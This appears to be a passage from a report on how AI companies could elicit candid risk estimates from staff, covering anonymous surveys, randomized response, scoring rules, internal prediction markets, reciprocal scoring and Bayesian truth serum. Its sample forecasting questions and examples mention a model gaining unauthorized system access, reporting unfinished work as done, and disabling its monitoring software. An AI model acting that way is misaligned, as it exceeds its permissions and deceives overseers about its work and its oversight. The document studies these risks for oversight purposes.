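None of the three surveys compared named and anonymous answers from the same people, so they can't show how much difference names make. Bensinger's results were higher than most of the estimates individuals had published under their own names, as one would expect if people lower their estimates in public. But three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's. One researcher reported giving unusually low probabilities for the early arrival of powerful AI in two conversations with people who seemed likely to be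 put off by high numbers, and realizing it afterwards.

### People who don't answer

In Bensinger's survey, 73 of the 117 recipients didn't respond. That is more than half, so their answers could have put the median for the whole group anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Larger surveys have the same problem. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 (roughly 14%) did. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe, at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took existential risk for granted. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply because she generally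 ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She speculated that people who do reply are more junior, or keener to have their voices heard.

Employees of an AI company may also skip the form because they have a high estimate and don't trust the promise of anonymity. A company that reports only the answers it received will then understate the concern among its staff, or overstate it if the people who don't bother to respond are mostly those who see no danger.

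The company can still send reminders without learning who said what if it records who has responded separately from their answers, much as polling stations cross voters off a list but collect unmarked ballots. It should publish the number of people it asked next to the number who answered. It could also add "I would rather not say" to the form, which would help distinguish people who are reluctant to answer from those who are too busy.

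### Randomized response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to protect respondents even if someone sees their answers with their names attached. An AI company could use the method as follows.

1. It writes a sensitive statement, such as "I think there is more than a 1% chance that this model will cause a catastrophe", and its opposite, "I think the chance is 1% or less."
2. Each respondent privately uses a random device, such as a spinner. It picks the sensitive statement with probability p and the opposite statement otherwise.
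3. The respondent says whether the chosen statement is true for them, without revealing which one it was.
4. The company counts the yeses and works out roughly how many people hold the high estimate.

If a share s of the staff hold the high estimate, the expected share of yeses is

p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s).

Solving for s gives the estimate

s = (observed yes share + p − 1)/(2p − 1).

Suppose p is 0.75 and 20% of staff hold the high estimate. The expected share of yes answers is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%, and the formula gives (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5 = 20%, the true share.

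A manager who sees that an engineer answered yes can't tell which statement the engineer was answering, but still learns something. If 20% of staff hold the high estimate, a yes raises the chance that the engineer holds it from 20% to about 43% (0.15/0.35). Moving p closer to 0.5 gives more protection, but at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information.

The drawback is noise. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error, is

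√(y(1 − y)/n)/(2p − 1),

where y is the expected share of yeses and n is the number of respondents. In this example it is about 24 percentage points for 16 people and 5 points for 400. An ordinary anonymous question, answered honestly, would have standard errors of 10 and 2 points. Warner's method therefore needs almost six times as many people to be equally precise.

With 16 people, the formula can give a negative number of worried employees. In this example, that happens if three or fewer say yes, which would occur about 13% of the time. Surveying the whole team doesn't solve this, because the spinner alone adds an error of about 22 percentage points. A company with 400 respondents could use the method to find out whether a sizeable minority is hiding its concern, but the method is too imprecise to be worth using with 16.

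Respondents also have to follow the instructions. Suppose nobody holds the high estimate, but 10% of people are confused or careless and answer at random. The expected share of yes answers is then 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 27.5%, and the formula gives 5% as the share of staff who hold the high estimate.

Errors like this occur in practice. Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann tested several related methods on more than 6,000 people who had played online dice games, where the researchers could check who had cheated. Two versions of randomized response were no better than asking directly. In another method, the crosswise model, people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. This method missed fewer cheaters but wrongly counted more honest players as cheaters. A company that made the same mistake would think it had more dissenters than it does.

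### What a company loses without names

If the survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had been anonymous, Anthropic could not have asked five people why their answers seemed contradictory. It could still have clarified the question and asked everyone to answer again. That would also have avoided checking only the worrying answers, but it wouldn't have revealed what any particular person had been thinking.

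Anonymity also makes it hard to give an expert's answer more weight. An engineer who has spent 300 hours testing a model counts the same as someone who tried it once, unless the company asks respondents how many hours they have used it. In a small survey, even a broad category such as "more than 100 hours" may identify the engineer. Anonymous respondents also get no credit for good estimates, although a company can give them some by scoring forecasts under pseudonyms.

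Anonymous surveys also risk careless answers. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most people who answer surveys on extinction do a careful risk analysis, and people have less reason to do one if they never have to explain their number. Someone might also answer 90% in the hope of stopping a launch, which can raise the mean of a small survey. The company can't safely ignore that answer, because a sincere and well-informed dissenter could give the same one.

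A sensible compromise for most companies is to attach names to evidence but not to probabilities. Before the survey, staff would write signed notes about what they have seen the model do, including failed tests and suspicious behavior. Colleagues could question them about the notes, and experts would get credit for their work. Everyone would then read the notes and give a probability on an unsigned form. The Federal Reserve's experience gives this some support. When its members expected the public to read their words, they brought more data but asked fewer questions while discussing what to do. An employee who fears the consequences of signing even a factual note would need other protection, such as a legal channel for anonymous reports.

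To link answers over time without names, the company could have each respondent draw a numbered card unseen from a box and write its number on the form in every round. This would stop anyone from answering twice and show how each person's estimate changed, without telling the company whose it was. Some people will lose their cards, and the company should let them draw new ones, even though it can then no longer link their earlier and later answers.

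## Running forecasting tournaments and internal markets

An engineer who writes a risk estimate on an unsigned form gains nothing by being right. A company can reward accuracy by asking whether specific events will happen within a few months and then scoring the answers. In a forecasting tournament, participants state probabilities and compete for the best score. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate. Either method can reward candor, but the reward has to outweigh any harm an alarming answer does to the person who gives it.

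### How a small penalty can erase a small risk

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts 75% scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't.

Suppose an engineer's held estimate is p and the reported estimate is r. The engineer expects a score of

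p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (r − p)² is smallest when r = p. The engineer therefore does best by reporting the probability they actually believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Now add a social cost. This is only an illustration, and the size of the cost is invented. Colleagues dislike high numbers, and the engineer feels this as a penalty of k points per unit of reported risk. The engineer then minimizes

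(r − p)² + kr.

The derivative, 2(r − p) + k, is zero when r = p − k/2. If k = 0.04, someone who believes the probability is 20% reports 18%. Anyone who believes it is 2% or less reports zero, because a probability can't be negative.

In this example, an engineer who honestly reports 2% loses 0.0008 points to disapproval. That is enough to make reporting zero the better choice, because the Brier score barely distinguishes 2% from zero. Reporting zero worsens the expected score by only 0.0004, and it would take roughly 800 such questions to tell a difference that small from luck.

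A company can give the score more weight by multiplying it by m. The best report then becomes p − k/(2m), so with m = 10 the engineer who believes the risk is 2% reports 1.8%. On a team that admires alarming answers, the penalty could become a reward, with k at perhaps −0.04, and with m = 1 the same engineer would report 4%.

A logarithmic score treats small probabilities differently. The forecaster scores −ln(r) if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, and lower is again better. This rule is also proper. With the same kind of penalty, the best report satisfies

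r × [1 + k(1 − r)] = p,

which for small probabilities is close to r = p/(1 + k). With k = 0.04, a belief of 2% becomes a report of about 1.9%. That comparison flatters the logarithmic score, which runs on a different scale, so k should probably be larger. But even with k = 1, a belief of 2% becomes about 1%, and a belief of 0.2% becomes about 0.1%. No finite penalty can push the report to zero, because a forecast of zero would score infinitely badly if the event happened.

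The logarithmic score therefore suits questions about unlikely events, because the reports still show who believes a risk is ten times larger than others do, at least among people under similar pressure. But one unlucky event can ruin a good forecaster's record, so a company would have to set a minimum answer, such as 0.01%, and some people under pressure would choose it.

### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

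*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analyzed markets at three large companies. Google let all its employees trade, mostly on whether the company would meet quarterly goals such as launching a product on time. Ford invited staff with relevant expertise to predict weekly car sales and which new features focus groups would like. Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes basic materials, picked 58 people to forecast matters such as commodity prices and unemployment, and 57 of them took part.

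The researchers compared the markets' squared errors with those of in-house experts:

| Company | Forecast | In-house expert's forecast | Market's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Demand for its products | Ranges the expert considered equally likely | 27% lower |
| Ford | Weekly sales of six models | Official sales forecast | 26% lower |
| Koch | Economic figures | Ranges the expert considered equally likely | 8% lower |
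| Koch | Economic figures | A threshold the expert considered a 50:50 bet | 9% lower |

Ford provided the toughest test of a market against experts, because the company plans production around its experts' sales forecasts. But the comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The experts at Google and Koch made forecasts only to help set up the markets, so they may have put less effort into forecasting. Cowgill helped create Google's markets, so he was partly evaluating his own project.

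Traders in Google's internal markets were too optimistic about the company. They overpriced on-time completion of projects by about 24 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for other biases. Markets on demand and product quality showed no significant optimism, and markets on outside news leaned toward pessimism. Traders' moods also affected prices. When Google's share price rose by 2%, they priced good outcomes 3 to 4 percentage points higher than on an average day.

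People working on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet that it would succeed. They may have wanted to impress management or may have believed in their colleagues. Experienced programmers at headquarters were less optimistic and earned more from their trades. As skilled traders bet against the optimism and less skilled ones dropped out, the bias nearly disappeared by the end of the two and a half years studied.

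Ford's traders overrated new car features too. Features that drew only lukewarm support from employees apparently never reached the required level of interest in focus groups. The data cover only the first 15 days of those markets, so it is unclear whether practice would have helped. Koch's markets showed almost no bias, perhaps because its staff were forecasting events they didn't control or take credit for.

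For an AI company, forecasting whether its own safeguards will hold is more like Google forecasting whether it will meet deadlines than Koch forecasting commodity prices. So the company should expect its first forecasts to be too optimistic, especially those from the team that built the safeguards.

The company should also recruit participants from different teams and offices. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found strong correlations between the trades of Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another. If 20 people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average estimate is only about as accurate as the average of three people with independent errors, because 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3.

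### Why companies abandoned their markets

Google executives sometimes acted on unwelcome forecasts from the company's internal market. For six quarters in a row, the company failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily against success. A senior executive joked at a company meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Management changed its plans and made the hire the next quarter.

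Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management had a market shut down or restricted after it predicted trouble for a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle, which they could not name. They suggest that executives may prefer a vague measure of a disappointing project, already know about the trouble and not want to spread the news, or worry about creating inside information. A company collecting risk estimates should decide before asking the first question that leaders can't cancel a question because they dislike the forecast.

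Many markets ended without any such conflict. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 report that Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote for a lending company, advises most companies against internal markets. Hewlett-Packard's market apparently ended when its academic collaboration did, and Google's first market ended after its main advocates left. The three are much more certain that companies drop these markets than they are about the reasons. The likely reasons they list include clumsy software, the difficulty of writing questions that matter to a decision, and the embarrassment that candid forecasts cause. They also suspect that a 20% improvement in decisions might be too small for anyone to notice.

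In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, mwstory makes a more practical case against internal tournaments. The writer worked on the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, and says an internal tournament usually costs six figures or more. Most people don't enjoy forecasting, so a small organization may struggle to find enough participants. Those who do enjoy it want questions with indisputable answers, but leaders often care about other questions. A tournament also can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to ask about. For example, nobody at Anthropic would have written a question about the missing filters on its contractor platforms before someone suspected they were missing.

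mwstory makes an exception for subjects where people have strong incentives to mislead, or where strong emotions lead them to honest mistakes. Both conditions plausibly apply to the risks of an employer's AI models. The writer is also promoting an alternative, in which a panel of proven forecasters writes briefings on a broad topic, so some of the criticism is salesmanship. But the point about unasked questions is a good one, and an AI company should let any employee propose a question. It will need an editor to rewrite most of them.

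### Scoring the reasoning or the result

A company also has to decide whether to reward people for accurate forecasts, for good reasoning, or for both. Earlier laboratory studies mostly favored judging people on their reasoning. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, point out that those studies usually lasted a single session, which left people little chance to learn from results.

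The researchers ran their own experiment in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Everyone in the main comparison received the same training and was randomly assigned to one of three kinds of accountability. One group received Brier scores, which measure accuracy. Another received process scores, based half on habits that had accompanied accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations. The third group received both scores, weighted equally.

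| Basis of accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Chang and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so their scores run from 0 to 2. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always put 63% on the correct answer would score 0.277, and one who always put 59% on it would score 0.330. The group judged only on reasoning was significantly less accurate than the other two, and the gap between it and the group judged only on accuracy grew over time. The differences between individual forecasters were smaller, and those judged on both reasoning and accuracy were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone.

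People judged on reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers updated their forecasts in response, the forecasts improved 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. This makes the combined system attractive for an AI company, which needs to know how dangerous someone thinks a model is and why.

A separate group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.411 compared with 0.282 for a similar group judged on accuracy. That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign people to the unaccountable group at random, and its members received no training or feedback.

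Forecasters in the tournament could answer up to 137 questions in ten months, whereas an AI company may have only 20 or 30 to ask. The forecasters also had no employer with a stake in their answers, so the experiment shows that scores can help people learn, but not that they can overcome pressure from a boss.

Tetlock and Mellers discuss the same choice for American intelligence agencies, which had emphasized process. A 2007 directive listed eight standards for analysts. Seven concerned matters such as describing sources and expressing uncertainty, and the eighth was to make accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish.

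Supporters of process accountability argue that judging analysts on results punishes bad luck and encourages them to stay close to the consensus, since an agency can't fire everyone. People also manipulate the results they are judged on. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose, the managers changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance to produce steady earnings growth. Forecasters could similarly improve their scores by choosing easy questions or by insisting that a wrong forecast was only early.

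Supporters of outcome accountability reply that process rules can turn into rituals, with analysts spending their effort on looking rigorous. They also argue that scoring results protects dissenters, because an analyst whose colleagues dismiss an unpopular forecast as sloppy can point to the record if the forecast comes true. This is probably the best reason for an AI company to keep scores, since a dissenter otherwise has little evidence to offer against a majority of reassuring answers.

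Tetlock and Mellers recommend inexpensive experiments with combined systems rather than choosing one system. They also warn that accountability may only change which errors people make. A company that punishes missed dangers will get more warnings, so it will have fewer misses and more false alarms even if its staff are no better than before at telling dangerous models from safe ones. The company has to track both kinds of error to detect this.

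### What AI developers have disclosed

AI developers have published almost nothing about internal forecasting tournaments. None appears to have released results from one in which its staff forecast the risks of its own models, though some may run such tournaments privately.

The nearest known example is Google's second internal market, Gleangen, which employees started in 2020 because of the uncertainty around the coronavirus. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, anybody can create a question on it, which is unusual for a prediction market because most people are very bad at writing questions. Most of Gleangen's questions are secret because they concern Google's own plans. Google does not appear to have said whether the forecasts influence its AI safety decisions.

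In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that most of the company's employees don't necessarily share this official view. A forecasting tournament among staff would show how widely they disagree. It would also need a more precise question, because people could disagree about whether a model matches a Nobel Prize winner.

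### Questions a company could score within six months

The sample questions below cover January 1 to June 30, 2027. Each needs a named referee who makes no forecasts.

| Subject | Question | How the referee settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Will one of our models gain unauthorized access to a computer system outside its test environment? | The security team's log, as of July 31 |
| Incident | Will we take more than 14 days to discover any incident of that kind? | Dates in the same log; void if it lists no incident |
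| Benchmark | What share of 200 unpublished cybersecurity tasks will our best model complete? | One run on June 15, with tools and budget fixed in advance |
| Benchmark | Will our best model complete a specified week-long research task without help in at least three of ten attempts? | Ten runs in June, graded by two researchers from other teams |
| Safeguard failure | Will outside testers find a method that gets past our biological-weapons filter on at least eight of ten fixed requests? | 200 paid hours of testing in May |
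| Safeguard failure | Will an audit find any platform where that filter was off for more than 24 hours? | An audit of every product and internal platform in June |
| Safeguard failure | Will our model report unfinished work as done in more than 15 of 1,000 randomly chosen internal tasks? | Two human reviewers, using tasks from May |
| Outside review | Will outside reviewers rate any objection to our next risk report as critical? | The published review; void if none appears by June 30 |

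For questions about numbers, such as the share of cybersecurity tasks, participants should give a probability for each of several ranges. They can use past results as a starting point. For instance, in Anthropic's June sample of 886 uses, the model reported unfinished or unverified work as done in 16, or about 18 in 1,000.

The company should commit to running each benchmark and telling participants the result, whatever it is. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that a developer may prefer not to report a high score on a cyberattack benchmark because it would attract scrutiny. Forecasters can also misjudge progress on a familiar test even when the result is published. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, their median forecast for 2025 was 88%, but the best score was 81%.

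Incident questions have a different weakness. They count only the incidents that someone discovers, so a company with poor monitoring can have a clean incident log. Asking how long discovery takes helps a little, but an incident that nobody finds affects neither question. The audit and the outside testing are more reliable because auditors and testers deliberately look for failures.

Very easy questions are a waste of effort. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of forecasting rain in Phoenix on a summer day, when anyone can do well by always saying no. The company should include several questions whose outcome is in doubt, and compare people's scores only on questions they all answered. Good scores on these questions would still be only indirect evidence that someone's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe is accurate, and that estimate may never be checked.

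### Bets on failure, leaks and influence over results

A contract that pays out when a safeguard fails gives its owner a reason to want the failure. Tournament scores create the same incentive, but less visibly. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability r scores 2r − 1 points better if the event happens than if it doesn't. An engineer who forecasts a 90% chance that a filter will fail therefore scores 0.8 points better if it does, and might be slow to repair it.

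The opposite temptation, to keep an incident out of the log, is probably more common. An engineer who gives an incident a 3% chance scores 0.94 points better if the log shows no incident than if it shows one. If that engineer also decides what counts as an incident, the easiest way to protect the score is to classify a borderline case as something else. People who write the log or grade the tests should therefore not compete. Neither should anyone who can cause or prevent the outcome, although the company should still ask for these people's forecasts because they may know the most.

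Small prizes also limit the temptation to cheat. Google spent $10,000 per quarter, or about $25 to $100 for each active trader, and gave out raffle tickets in proportion to each trader's play money. If a company gives one large prize to the top scorer, honest reporting is no longer the best strategy, even under a proper scoring rule, and participants may exaggerate their forecasts to stand out. Larger rewards can outweigh the social penalty for alarming answers, but they also make cheating more profitable, so it may be better to reduce the penalty, for instance by letting people compete under pseudonyms.

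Staff can also influence results for good reasons. Suppose an engineer forecasts an 80% chance that outside testers will get past a filter, and the company strengthens the filter because of the warning. If the filter then holds, the engineer scores badly even though the warning helped. Tetlock and Mellers call this a self-negating prophecy. The company could avoid the problem by having testers also attack a saved copy of the old filter and scoring the forecast on that copy. If there is nothing to copy, as when the forecast is about an incident, the company should void the question when someone acts on the forecast, and credit the person who gave the warning.

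Leaks are a growing problem because employees can now bet on AI companies in public markets. The Information reported that four accounts on the betting site Polymarket made over $13,000 between them when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which raised suspicions of inside knowledge. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on that model reached nearly $10 million in a week. OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information in such markets, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes its policy against using that information for personal gain. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi have courted people with inside information, claiming that insiders' bets provide a signal amid the noise. Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR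 can help dodge risky bets* mentions similar allegations against employees of Google and the accounting firm KPMG.

An internal tournament could make this worse by giving every participant a well-informed estimate of a release date or a benchmark score. The company should forbid outside bets on anything its tournament covers. It should also hide the group's forecast until the question closes, which also keeps participants from copying one another. Hiding the forecast is easier in a tournament than in a market, where traders need to see the price.

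Some questions will still be too sensitive for a large group. Google's first market covered just over 60% of the company's quarterly goals and left out those that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. An AI company may likewise decide to keep questions about an undisclosed security flaw out of its market. It could put them to a dozen people who already know about the flaw, which is too few for an active market but enough for a scored survey.

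## Scoring answers that may never be checked

A company can score forecasts about incidents and benchmarks because the results arrive within months. It can't do this for human extinction, because no one would be alive to be paid for a correct forecast. Anyone who expects payment only if people survive does best by forecasting 0%, whatever they believe, even under the Brier score, which normally rewards honest forecasts.

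A forecast of a catastrophe with survivors is easier to score in principle, but one year without a catastrophe barely tests a forecast of 1%. Suppose each of a company's next ten models has a true 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of seeing none is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the chance per model were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be about 99%. Ten releases without a catastrophe therefore favor the lower estimate by only about 1.1 to 1, and roughly 330 such releases would be needed to favor that estimate by 20 to 1.

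In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that tournaments on questions whose answers may never be checked should also score people on how well they predict other people's judgments. Two of the methods below do this. Another involves looking for earlier events that would be more likely if the danger were real.

### Predicting another group's estimate

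Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the procedure:

1. The organizer recruits forecasters with good records and splits them into two groups that don't communicate.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. The closer the prediction is to that median, the larger the person's prize.

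If the other group is skilled and honest, a forecaster's best guess at its median is also their best guess at the truth. But people can agree on a bad answer. In one of the researchers' examples, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, or 500 million after careful modeling, and either way nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. To rule out agreement on zero, the researchers assume that everyone knows at least one forecaster always works hard, and that careful work leads everyone to the same figure.

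They tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers could later be checked. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for June 30, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. One randomly chosen group competed for $100 prizes for accurate forecasts. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had finished in the top 2% of earlier tournaments. A control group heard that a lottery would decide its prizes.

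People who predicted the panel were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes. On a scale where lower is better, their median scores were −0.52 and −0.53, compared with −0.34 for the control group. When the researchers scored the whole range of values people had given, not just the midpoint, those who predicted the panel did slightly worse than those scored on the outcomes (−0.51 compared with −0.61).

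This is good evidence that the method can replace an outcome under the right conditions. However, participants were told that the panel was known to be very accurate, and they did not know what it thought. Employees who predict their colleagues' estimates, by contrast, usually know the approved answer and can expect many colleagues to repeat it.

In the researchers' own model, a forecaster rewarded for matching others reports a weighted average of their own belief and the answer they expect others to give. The same formula describes a respondent who wants to agree with an audience. A larger prize makes the answer less candid. An engineer who believes the risk is 3% and expects colleagues to report 0.5% would report 1.75% if the truth and the prize mattered equally, and about 1.1% if the prize mattered three times as much.

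Even excellent forecasters with no employer to please sometimes reported estimates that differed from their beliefs. In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked 22 such forecasters, in two teams, how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of about 15%. The most common reason was that they used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

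The teams could also agree and still be wrong. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83, but the forecasters' median estimate for all COVID-19 deaths in 2021 was about 110,000. The country had recorded almost 317,000 by late September, and the forecasters had typically given a total above 300,000 only a 5% chance.

Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. An engineer who alone saw a worrying test result would score better by leaving it out of the forecast, because the other team won't have taken it into account. The researchers recommend large teams. If each person on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is 59% with five people but only 0.5% with 50. *Tell Me Why* (2025) instead proposes a mechanism that pays people for explaining their forecasts, with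 an extension for questions whose answers nobody will learn. A simpler option is for staff to share their evidence before anyone forecasts.

A company could also ask staff to predict the median estimate of an outside panel that has read the same evidence. Staff would then have a reason to give the approved answer only if they expected the panel to accept it. Cheating would also be harder because staff would have to coordinate with outsiders, whereas two colleagues in different groups could easily agree on a number.

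### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest use of reciprocal scoring on AI risk was in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. For long-run questions, the organizers used reciprocal scoring to encourage careful forecasts. The median estimates for AI were:

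| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the human population to below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), participants had four months to discuss their reasons and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views once they were less afraid of embarrassing feedback. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were about the distant future.

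That pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but it would also fit a consistent belief that the danger will come from much more capable systems. Even if people overestimate how concerned others are, the concern itself could still be justified.

The same caution applies to a finding in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) that participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower risk estimates. People often assume that others think as they do, so those with typical views will predict others well without any special insight into the risk. An AI company that ran such a contest could mistake the people closest to the prevailing view for the best judges of danger.

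### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers without knowing the correct one. An AI company could apply his method, called Bayesian truth serum, like this:

1. Each employee says whether they think a model has more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. Each also predicts what share of colleagues will say yes and what share will say no.
3. An answer earns the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share. (The average is a geometric mean.)
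4. Employees earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

If 30% say yes and the average prediction was 15%, everyone who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. The other 70% said no, compared with an average prediction of 85%, so they each score ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave them.

Honest answers can score well under this rule because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose everyone in a large company initially considers it equally likely that 10% or 40% of staff are worried about a model. A worried employee takes their own worry as evidence for the higher figure and expects 34% on average. An employee who isn't worried expects 22%. The worried employee can therefore expect the average prediction to be too low and "yes" to score well.

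If everyone else is honest, the worried employee expects to score about 0.17 for saying yes and −0.12 for saying no. An employee who isn't worried expects to score about 0.02 for saying no and −0.33 for saying yes. Both do better by telling the truth, but this result depends on having many respondents who start with the same beliefs about their colleagues.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method to ask psychologists at major US universities about questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 people, and 2,155 responded anonymously. They promised to donate to charity for every respondent. For one group, the size of the donation depended on how the scoring system rated the truthfulness of their answers.

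Admissions rose most clearly for stopping data collection early because the researcher had found the result they wanted (from 15.6% to 22.5%) and for presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted (from 27% to 35%). Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, though that difference could be due to chance. Incentives made almost no difference to admissions of some practices that respondents considered easier to defend, such as leaving some of a study's conditions out of a paper.

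The psychologists received an assurance that the scoring rule rewarded truthfulness and a link to Prelec's article, but no details of the rule. The experiment therefore shows that people may admit more when they believe dishonesty will cost a charity money. It is weaker evidence that they respond to the formula, and nobody checked whether the extra admissions were true. The psychologists also weren't reporting to an employer that preferred a particular answer.

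Now suppose 30% of an AI company's staff privately hold the high estimate, but only 5% are willing to report it. The method rewards those 5% for saying yes only if their colleagues predict a smaller share. If colleagues predict 5%, saying yes scores zero. If they predict 10%, it scores ln(0.05/0.10), or about −0.69, so the few candid people lose as much as they gained in the first example.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the method to training language models and discusses two of its weaknesses. The reward for honesty shrinks when people already know how common each answer is, so a company that publishes the results of one survey, which is otherwise good practice, weakens the incentive in the next. The method can also fail in very small groups, and in one example with three respondents, honesty isn't the best strategy. Even with 16 respondents, a second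 yes raises the score for that answer by 0.69, so one colleague's choice can matter as much as the whole reward in the first example.

Related methods, known as peer prediction, score an answer by how much it helps predict someone else's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honesty is only one of many stable outcomes, and that uninformative answers can score at least as well. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a version designed to avoid this problem when evaluating and training language models. It scores each participant by how much their answer improves predictions of the others' answers. If everyone always says "low", no answer improves these predictions, so everyone scores zero. The paper proves that no other stable outcome gives participants a higher average score than honesty.

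That would help if a whole staff decided to be candid together, but it would not help an employee who is candid while everyone else repeats the approved answer, because their answer can't help predict one that never varies. Results from language models also can't show whether a modest reward would outweigh an employee's fear of a manager.

The predictions can be useful even if the company never calculates a score. John and colleagues also asked what share of the people who had used each practice would admit it. If 10% of an AI company's staff report a high estimate, and colleagues think only half of those who hold one would say so, the true share may be about 20%. That figure depends heavily on the colleagues' guesses. In the study, 1.7% of respondents admitted falsifying data, but the researchers arrived at 9% after combining that figure with two estimates based on respondents' guesses about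 other psychologists. An AI company should investigate a large gap between the reported and estimated shares before concluding that staff are hiding their views, because gossip could also produce one.

### Early indicators

An early indicator is an observable event that is more likely if a danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose an engineer gives a 3% chance that a new model is dangerous. The company will watch for six months to see whether the model ever disables its monitoring software. The engineer thinks this has a 40% chance of happening if the model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is safe. If it happens, the engineer's estimate should become

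(0.03 × 0.40)/(0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.10) ≈ 11%.

If it doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

In a workplace with an approved answer, this method has an important advantage over the other two. Once the company has defined the event and chosen an independent referee, neither the leaders' opinion nor the majority's can change the result. But the approved answer can still affect how people interpret the result. If staff say that a safe model would have a 35% chance of disabling its monitoring, then the estimate rises from 3% to only 3.4% when the event happens.

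The company can't check those two probabilities separately, because it may never learn whether the model was dangerous. It can only score the engineer's overall forecast of the event, which is 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.10, or 10.9%. A colleague who is sure the model is safe, but thinks a safe model has a 10.9% chance of disabling its monitoring, would get the same score.

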